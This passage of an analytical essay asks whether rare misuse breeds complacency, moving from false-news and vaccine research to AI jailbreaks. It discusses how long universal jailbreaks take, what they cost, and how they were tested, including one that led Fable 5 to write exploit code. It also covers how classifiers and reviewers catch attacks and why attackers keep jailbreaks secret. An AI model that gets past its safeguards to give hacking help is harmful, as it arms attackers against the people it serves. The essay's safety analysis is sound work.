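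An earlier version of the paper, *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023), reported a somewhat different result from the same number of participants. In that version, people who saw more false news became more sceptical, mainly by rejecting more true headlines. An effect that appears in only one of the two versions is probably small. Eighteen headlines may also be too few to change what people expect, although Orchinik, Rand and Bhui found that 16 were enough to change how people responded to repeated headlines.

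People whose feeds contained more false content grew less trusting of the news and more overconfident about their ability to spot falsehoods, which is close to the opposite of useful vigilance.

Sharing may matter more than belief, since one person who shares a false story exposes others to it. In *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024) tested 1,387 people on a simulated social media feed. One version had 40 true and 40 false headlines, and the other had the same 40 true headlines but only ten false ones. To share more false headlines in total in the second version, people would have had to share them at more than four times the rate. The sharing rates did not differ significantly. People were somewhat more likely to like or share a false headline in the second version (p = 0.042),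 but that version was also shorter, and people liked more posts near the start.

Children provide some of the best evidence that exposure can make people check more. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, tested 122 children aged four to seven. Those who had heard false statements gathered more evidence before accepting a new claim on a different subject, and the more falsehoods they had heard, the more they checked. However, the children could recognise these falsehoods, and people would not learn to check more from a fake they didn't detect.

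Outside the laboratory, false stories are much rarer than in any of these feeds, making up less than 1% of the news people consume by some estimates. An ideal-observer model gives a rough idea of how this affects belief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by about 1.12 standard deviations. If we treat that as a d′ of 1.12, an ideal reader who knew that half of all headlines were false would believe 29% of the false ones, or about 144 in every 1,000 headlines. If the same reader knew that only 1% were false, they would believe nearly all of the false ones, but there would be only ten in every 1,000 headlines.

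### How a false claim gains from exposure

Exposure to false content can make people warier of its source but more likely to believe the particular claim they saw. Psychologists call this increase in belief the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment described in *Illusory implications*, people read some false statements as part of an unrelated task. Minutes or weeks later, they rate those statements as more likely to be true than statements they have not seen.

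Repeating a claim can raise belief in it only slightly. In an experiment by Orchinik, Rand and Bhui with 4,966 participants, repeating a headline raised belief in it by about two points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 1.5 points smaller when the feed was mostly false, so people do learn to give repetition less weight when a source is unreliable. That still doesn't amount to protection, because exposure protects people from a claim only if seeing it makes them believe it less.

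Research on actual false news stories is consistent with this. In *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, Guess, Lockett and colleagues found that reading such stories mainly led people to believe the claims in them. They found little sign of the wider political effects that many commentators feared.

The effect of seeing a claim depends partly on whether people think about its accuracy the first time. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeating a headline increased belief in it less if participants had first judged whether it was true, whereas first judging how interesting it was could leave them more susceptible. People scrolling through a feed are usually looking for something interesting, so accidental exposure is likely to lack the attention to accuracy that makes inoculation effective.

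### When warnings cover only some of the fakes

Social media companies have sometimes attached warnings to stories that fact-checkers found false. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so many false stories carry no warning. Readers may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a story is true, which is called the implied truth effect.

It can be reasonable to infer that a headline without a warning label is more likely to be true. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 20 of the 50 false ones. Of the 80 unlabelled headlines, 30 are false, so a reader who knew this should raise their estimate that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 62.5%. That estimate is right on average, but it also makes the 30 unlabelled false headlines more credible to the reader.

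In an experiment with 5,271 people recruited online, warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them, but people rated headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some did, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with warnings and 36.2% of those without.

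We can use these figures to test the strong version. If warnings cover a share s of false headlines, people share

0.161s + 0.362(1 − s)

of all false headlines. This exceeds the original 29.8% when s is below about 32%. So if fact-checkers covered only a fifth of false stories, people would share 32.2% of them, more than with no warnings at all.

This is one of the few cases in the evidence where a partial safeguard might raise total harm. But the calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled stories stays the same size no matter how few stories are labelled. A reader who hardly ever sees a warning has little reason to infer anything from a missing one, so the break-even point is probably below 32%, and there may not be one. The effect is also easy to remove. When the researchers marked some true headlines as verified, people no longer assumed that an unlabelled story had passed a check,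 and they shared only 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines.

An AI fact-checker can have a similar effect when its verdict is uncertain. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged 20 true and 20 false headlines, some of them with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and they believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

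Labelling content as AI-generated, without indicating whether it is accurate, lowers belief in true content as well as false content. People are sceptical of headlines with this label even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them.

### The cost of doubting real evidence

Warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) can have the same drawback. In *Misinformation Is a Threat Because (Other) People are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi cite research by Ternovski and colleagues (2022) in which alarm about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos. They also cite an experiment in which people who read politicians' and journalists' remarks about fake news became less trusting of the media and less likely to believe true news.

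Even warnings and fact-checks may lower the credibility of accurate news, as they did in research reported by Lubag (2024) in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*. *Misinformation in action*, which combined surveys with records of what people did online, links long-term exposure to false news to lower trust in mainstream media. That study can't show whether the exposure caused the distrust, because people who already distrust mainstream media may look for alternatives.

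General doubt is especially wasteful when false news is rare. Suppose a warning makes people five percentage points less likely to believe any headline, true or false. If ten of 1,000 headlines were false, the warning would prevent half a false belief on average and about 50 true ones. If half the headlines were false, it would prevent 25 of each. So when false news becomes rare and people grow less suspicious, much of the suspicion they lose was doing more harm than good.

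People were probably too suspicious to begin with, at least in experiments. Pfänder and Altay found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than at recognising true news as true. However, participants in most experiments see far more false headlines than they would at home. If Orchinik is right about how people adapt, this exposure would itself make participants more suspicious.

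Warnings can make people doubt some sources without doubting everything. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* reports that people who read news coverage of misinformation, most of which blamed social media, trusted news on social media less but print news more. This suggests that people can direct their doubt at a particular source if a warning identifies it as the problem. Whether the change in trust is an improvement depends on how reliable each source is.

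### How far does the vaccine analogy go?

The vaccine analogy supports deliberate warnings much better than it supports tolerating misuse. A vaccine gives someone a controlled dose without the disease, while misuse exposes people to the harmful false content itself.

In Butler and colleagues' experiment, some participants received something close to a controlled dose of false content. Before entering the feed, they read a reminder about accuracy and rated a single false headline. Their odds of sharing false headlines were then about 30% lower, and they were no less likely to share true ones. The reminder worked at least as well in feeds where false headlines were rare as in the feed where half the headlines were false. Its effect may have faded by the end of the task in the feeds with fewer false headlines, but the experiment was too small to tell.

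The analogy also partly supports the scarcity argument because, as Philipson pointed out, demand for a vaccine falls as the disease becomes rarer. Philipson's research on measles found that American parents had their children vaccinated sooner where there were more cases. The share of American children starting school with measles vaccinations fell from about 95% before the Covid-19 pandemic to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. Distrust and disrupted clinics also contributed, so rarity doesn't explain the whole decline. In 2025 the country had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over 30 years, but that was still less than 1% of the roughly 500,000 a year that doctors reported before the vaccine arrived in 1963.

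A much worse lapse occurred with whooping cough in England and Wales. Doctors reported only about 2,000 cases in 1972, when roughly 80% of children were getting the vaccine. After a scare about its safety, that share fell to about 30%, and in 1978 there were more than 65,000 cases. Parents might have worried less about side effects if they had still been seeing the disease. Even so, there were fewer cases in 1978 than in an average year before vaccination, when doctors reported more than 100,000.

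Chickenpox is a closer medical parallel to tolerated exposure. The virus stays in the body and can cause shingles decades later, and contact with infected children may boost adults' immunity. For years Britain did not vaccinate all children against chickenpox, partly because models predicted that more adults would get shingles if the disease became rare. The United States had vaccinated children since 1995 without the predicted surge, and in 2023 Britain's vaccination committee recommended doing the same. The programme began in January 2026. Britain also gives older adults a shingles vaccine, which boosts their immunity without children having to catch chickenpox.

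## Are jailbreaks more harmful when they are rare?

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model it unlocks, whereas a fake $20 note can cost a shop $20 no matter who printed it. A jailbreak gives the user the model's abilities, minus any quality lost in getting past the safeguards.

That loss can be small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers its testers extracted this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), considers a result strong if the answer has at least 75% of the detail an unprotected model would give.

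A jailbreak also adds only what its user couldn't get elsewhere. Suppose a jailbroken model can complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks. If a freely available model can complete 50, the jailbreak adds 30. Once free models can complete 75, it adds only 5, although the jailbreak works as well as before. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

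The gap between models depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often models in a test could write a full working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and the weaker Opus 5 in 52.4%. The models were much closer at finding flaws. So a jailbreak that only got Fable 5 to find flaws would add little to what Opus 5 can do, while one that got it to write exploits could add a lot.

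Models have become more capable, and over the same period the best-defended ones have become harder to jailbreak. Average harm per jailbreak could therefore rise as jailbreaks become rarer, even if their rarity did not cause the increase.

### How hard jailbreaks have become to find

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system in its report, but some took much more work than others. Its experts jailbroke one model for biological misuse in ten minutes using a publicly known method, while a model released six months later took them more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

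Other topics are less well defended. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this AISI testing, that the same model could take about five hours to jailbreak on biology and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. In 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

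Testers have had less success with the latest models. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic contracted to attack Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,000 requests in about 74 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak. The firm obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but only with help from a second, weaker model. An automated attacker run by Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 queries.

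In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models from different companies. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

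These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The count of successes may also be too low. In FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the automated grader missed 21 of the 85 Gemini answers that human reviewers counted as successes.

All these figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak. They don't show how many criminals have one, how often they use it or how much damage they do with it. No study links the rarity of jailbreaks to the harm each one does, so the evidence for the scarcity argument here is indirect.

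### Do developers and testers relax?

People who test safeguards make the attacks themselves, whereas a cashier has to wait for counterfeit money to turn up. Testers therefore see thousands of attempts, however rare real misuse is. But they may rarely see an attack succeed, which could discourage them or persuade their employers to spend the money elsewhere.

So far developers seem to be doing more testing. OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the model's launch. Anthropic has also raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower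 ones, which gives outsiders a reason to keep looking for the rarest kind.

This evidence comes from companies that want to look careful, and it covers a short period in which their models were quickly becoming more dangerous. The companies might become complacent only after several quiet years. If they did, I would expect jailbreaks to become easier again, because AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. In one of its comparisons, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

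A developer could also become less vigilant by making its classifiers less strict. Their decision thresholds stay where the developer sets them even as attacks become rarer, but customers' complaints about false alarms give the developer a reason to loosen them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi estimated that Fable 5's safeguards blocked something like 5% of ordinary queries, and argued that Anthropic should work towards 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

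Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but resists an automated attacker about as well. Raising the blocking threshold alone should have made Fable 5.1 easier to attack, so the classifiers probably became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Part of the change is due to policy, however, because Anthropic now lets Fable look for flaws in source code. For a later model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin, according to its *System Card* (2026).

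### Who still gets through

If jailbreaks cost thousands of dollars or take many hours of expert work, the people who still manage them will be more skilled or better funded than before. This selection effect raises the average harm per jailbreak, but it cannot by itself raise total harm.

This effect may also be weaker for jailbreaks than for other attacks, because jailbreaking takes a different skill from the crime itself. Anthropic's draft scale separately measures how much a jailbreak would help someone who is already an expert hacker and how much skill with language models it takes to use. Someone who is very good at manipulating chatbots may know little about viruses, and a virologist may be unable to get past a classifier. Making jailbreaks harder therefore selects directly for skill at jailbreaking, and selects for skill at the crime only if the two tend to go together or the attacker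 can pay for help.

Expert hackers may also gain less from a jailbreak because they can already do much of the work themselves. A jailbreak could be useful mainly to novices if the model is weak, but could help experts too if the model is strong. The draft scale gives a jailbreak the top score for capability only if its output matches an expert's or greatly speeds experts up.

Money is a less effective barrier than skill. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking the strongest models costs $14,000, which would deter a teenager but not a successful ransomware gang. That is also more than 240 times the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5, so an attacker who doesn't need the best model can use that instead. Someone who studied only jailbreaks of Fable 5 might find a few very capable attackers and conclude that jailbreaks had become more dangerous, when in fact most of the other attackers had moved to a model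 with weaker safeguards.

### When an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret

Developers can easily find and fix a jailbreak that many people share online. Someone who spends weeks developing one has a reason to keep it secret, so they might use it for months.

A jailbreak that lasts longer doesn't necessarily do more harm. Suppose 1,000 people find a jailbreak on a forum and each uses it ten times before the developer blocks it three days later, for a total of 10,000 misuses. A criminal group that keeps another jailbreak secret and uses it ten times a day for 300 days would misuse it 3,000 times. The secret jailbreak lasts 100 times as long, but each use would have to do more than three times as much harm to match the public one's total. A group that chooses its targets carefully could plausibly manage that.

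Anthropic's draft scale gives its lowest discoverability score to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The score is a reasonable measure of how quickly a jailbreak will spread, but a poor measure of the harm done by a criminal who already has it.

The nearest comparison is with software exploits, which attackers also keep secret so that nobody fixes the flaw. Black-market prices might show how much that secrecy is worth to attackers, but FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the cost of searching, not what a buyer would pay. Unlike an exploit, which keeps working on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix, a jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers stops working for everyone once the developer blocks it. The developer can't block jailbreaks of an open-weight model, but anyone can remove the model's safeguards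 anyway, so a secret jailbreak of one has little value.

Every use of a jailbreak on a company's servers also passes through systems the company can monitor. Anthropic retains data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But if the damage appears only months later, the records of how it began may be gone.

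Rare jailbreaks could each do more harm if their rarity makes reviewers less vigilant. If each use has a 1% chance of leading the developer to discover the jailbreak, its owner can expect about 100 uses. If carelessness halves that chance, the owner can expect about 200, so each secret jailbreak does twice as much harm. Total harm would still fall if restrictions had removed more than half of such jailbreaks.

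### One true alert in 106

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only one alert in 106 is true. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

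share of alerts that are true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

The table shows what happens to the same filter as harmful requests become rarer.

| Harmful requests | True alerts per 10 million requests | False alerts per 10 million requests | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
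| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 |

As harmful requests become rarer, the number of false alerts hardly changes, so reviewers do almost as much work to find far fewer harmful requests. About half the alerts are true when one request in 1,000 is harmful, but only about 1% are true when one in 100,000 is. These percentages almost exactly match how often targets appeared in the two conditions of the 2005 visual-search experiment, whose participants missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

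If reviewers missed true alerts at the same rates, the reviewers and the filter together would miss about 1,165 of 10,000 harmful requests in the first case and about 34 of 100 in the second. The share missed would nearly triple, from 12% to 34%, but the number missed would fall by 97%. Reading transcripts is a different task from searching a screen, and the real miss rates could be worse. But even if reviewers caught nothing in the second case, they would miss only 100 harmful requests, far fewer than 1,165.

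A careless reviewer may not let a harmful request through, because a request that a classifier blocks automatically stays blocked whether or not anyone reads the alert. Reviewers matter more for later steps, such as closing an attacker's account or noticing that someone has found a new way past the filter.

Real classifiers can raise many more false alarms than the one in this example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 5%, and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at most one triggered session in 500 would be malicious. Anthropic deliberately chose to block many harmless requests rather than miss a dangerous one.

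Reviewing so many alerts takes a lot of time but may still be practical. At five minutes each, 106 alerts would take about nine hours. For comparison, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic used an AI model to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine vulnerabilities. If each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, as the paper assumes, reviewers spend between 2.5 and ten hours for each genuine flaw.

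Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single alerts. With this filter, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests would trigger about one alert, while an attacker who sends 100 harmful ones would trigger about 95. This works best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, since a jailbreak that gets past the filter will trigger few alerts. It works less well when the account belongs to a security professional, whose legitimate work can trigger many alerts.

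The same arithmetic can distort counts of jailbreaks. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which an automated tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. Such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 1% of attempts really succeeded, only about one in 34 reported successes would be real. Unchecked reports therefore become less reliable as models become harder to jailbreak.

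### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

After a single reported jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It issued the directive on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* cited a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Amazon had raised the problem with US officials.

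Anthropic said in a statement that day that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company believed the order was about a narrow jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling models over a finding like this would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

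According to a fuller account Anthropic gave on 30 June, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that it repeated the exploit task on eight other models, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could do it. If so, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already get, regardless of how strong the model behind the safeguards was. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

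The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on the severity scale, so that companies and governments would have a common way to judge future jailbreaks.

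In Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the order could achieve only a short delay, because cheaper models with better supporting software could come close to Fable's performance. The order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence.

If the scarcity argument is right, officials should pay less attention as serious jailbreaks become rare. In this case they reacted very strongly to what seems to have been a minor one. Their reaction is closer to the results of Levari and colleagues' experiments, in which people who saw fewer threatening faces began to call milder ones threatening. But this is only one case, and Fable 5's unusual hacking ability could explain the reaction just as well.

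## Does restricting AI leave defenders less prepared?

A hospital's protection against hackers depends partly on whether it has installed the latest updates, tested its backups and funded both. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather governments focus on this kind of work than on restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed resilience as one of the main defences against AI misuse. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain why they consider restriction a weak alternative.

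Countries have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. If restriction were the main defence, a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it. But screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping power companies secure their networks protect people no matter where a dangerous model comes from.

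Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, which security researchers already use. These programs feed unexpected input into other software until something breaks. Anyone can download them, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. On the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before companies learned to patch quickly and to pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

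Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a failed restriction does more damage where resilience is lacking. The scarcity argument makes a stronger claim, because it requires the restriction to cause the neglect of resilience. They mostly blame that neglect on political difficulty. Resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US federal government does badly, whereas a president can act against a company alone. If that is the reason, governments would probably neglect hospitals' software even without restricting AI. Restriction would be at fault only if it used up money or political will that would otherwise have gone to resilience, or let officials feel that they had dealt with the problem. The second is plausible, since Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions "morally satisfying" for putting the burden on the companies that create the risk.

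### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that restriction can't last but sees more value in delay. She reasons that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a model from a few years ago gets much cheaper. A government can track who is at the frontier by watching a small number of huge data centres. But to keep hackers from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid, it would have to keep a fixed level of ability out of their reach, even as that ability takes less and less computing power.

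Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The delay may be even shorter, since *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate of a year or less.

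Delay provides an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner's suggestions include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new capability private for some months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

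Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Infrastructure companies might also be unable to change their security practices in time.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can discourage attempts at harmful use, defend against them, or repair the damage afterwards. These responses roughly correspond to the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success. None of them makes the model harder to get, and the paper presents them as a complement to restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that limiting access might help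 in the short run, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what happens during the delay.

### A model of delay

Suppose the harm attackers do each month equals the number of exposed systems, which starts at 100, and active defenders fix 10% of the remaining systems each month. If everyone gets a capability immediately and defenders start work at the same time, total harm in the long run is

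100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 units.

If release comes D months later, and exposure changes by a fraction g each month until then, total harm is

100 × (1 + g)^D / 0.1.

With a delay of six months, the result depends heavily on g:

| During the delay | Exposed systems at release | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 10% a month | 53 | 531 |
| Defenders fix 2% a month | 89 | 886 |
| Nothing changes | 100 | 1,000 |
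| Exposure grows 5% a month | 134 | 1,340 |

In the first case, the delay prevents 469 units of harm, exactly the amount attackers would otherwise have done in those six months. Defenders fix the same systems on the same schedule, but no one attacks during the delay. If jailbreaks or stolen models still allow a tenth of the usual harm in that period, total harm rises only to 578 units.

If nobody prepares during the delay, the same harm comes later. Delay makes the harm worse only if companies become more exposed in the meantime. They might cut their security budgets when no attacks come, as the scarcity argument implies. They might also keep installing new software without checking it, but this counts against restriction only if releasing the AI earlier would have made them more careful.

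Some defenders will use the delay and others won't. Suppose half the systems belong to companies that fix 10% of their exposed systems each month, while exposure in the other half grows by 5% a month. At release, 94 systems are exposed and total harm is 936, only slightly less than with no delay. At those rates, the delay reduces harm only if the companies making fixes own more than about 42% of the systems.

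How quickly defenders respond after release matters at least as much. If they prepare well during the delay but then fix only 5% a month, perhaps because the threat seems to be under control or they treat the release as the end of the work, total harm is about 1,063 instead of 531.

### How long the delay lasts

In hacking, open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models. Lee and Barry (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October.

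AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind on simulated attacks that take many steps, such as a break-in at a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it had fewer simulations than tasks. Epoch AI's higher estimate doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October, because Epoch AI used different tests.

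The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held, even after the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in spring 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and the two models performed about equally well on three new simulations.

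Open-weight models are closer behind in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, and 177 days for Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon. In May, Epoch AI estimated the gap at four months. The gap in general benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to how much time defenders have, though in this case it underestimates that time, which is the safer error.

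In the model above, total harm is 349 units with a ten-month delay and 656 with a four-month delay, if defenders work equally hard during both. Harm would therefore nearly double if the lag shrank from ten months, the top of AISI's 2025 range, to four months, the bottom of its 2026 range.

These lags are a rough guide to how much time restriction can give defenders. Some of the delay would exist anyway, because a company that wants to publish an open-weight model has to train it first. Restriction makes it harder for attackers to use the best closed model in the meantime. Defenders can gain extra time if a developer gives them early access, or just a warning, before releasing the model publicly.

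When the time runs out, little of the original protection remains. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Price won't deter attackers either. One attempt at AISI's network break-in cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

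### What defenders fixed under Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use such a delay began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said at the launch that others would soon have similar capabilities. Its plan was therefore close to Toner's, since it expected the restriction to be temporary.

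The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

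But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Large companies seem to have managed the fixing. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

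Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. In May Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the flaws Mythos Preview had found in more than 1,000 open-source projects would prove serious. It had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2% of the 3,900. Anthropic said it was still early and expected many more patches soon. It also said some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

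The pace has not obviously improved since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some of the findings may not need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

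VulnCheck sells security products, and the record leaves out much of what Glasswing did. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the record covers only open-source projects, so it misses whatever partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own software. It probably misses some open-source fixes too. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record lists as fixed. Still, even five times as many fixes as the record lists would cover only 3% of the findings. Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims.

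In the model's table, companies that maintain their own code may be near the first row, while many open-source projects are closer to the row where nothing changes. The restriction is hard to blame for that, because maintainers were already short of time to deal with the reports they had, and a public release in April would have added to those reports without giving them more time.

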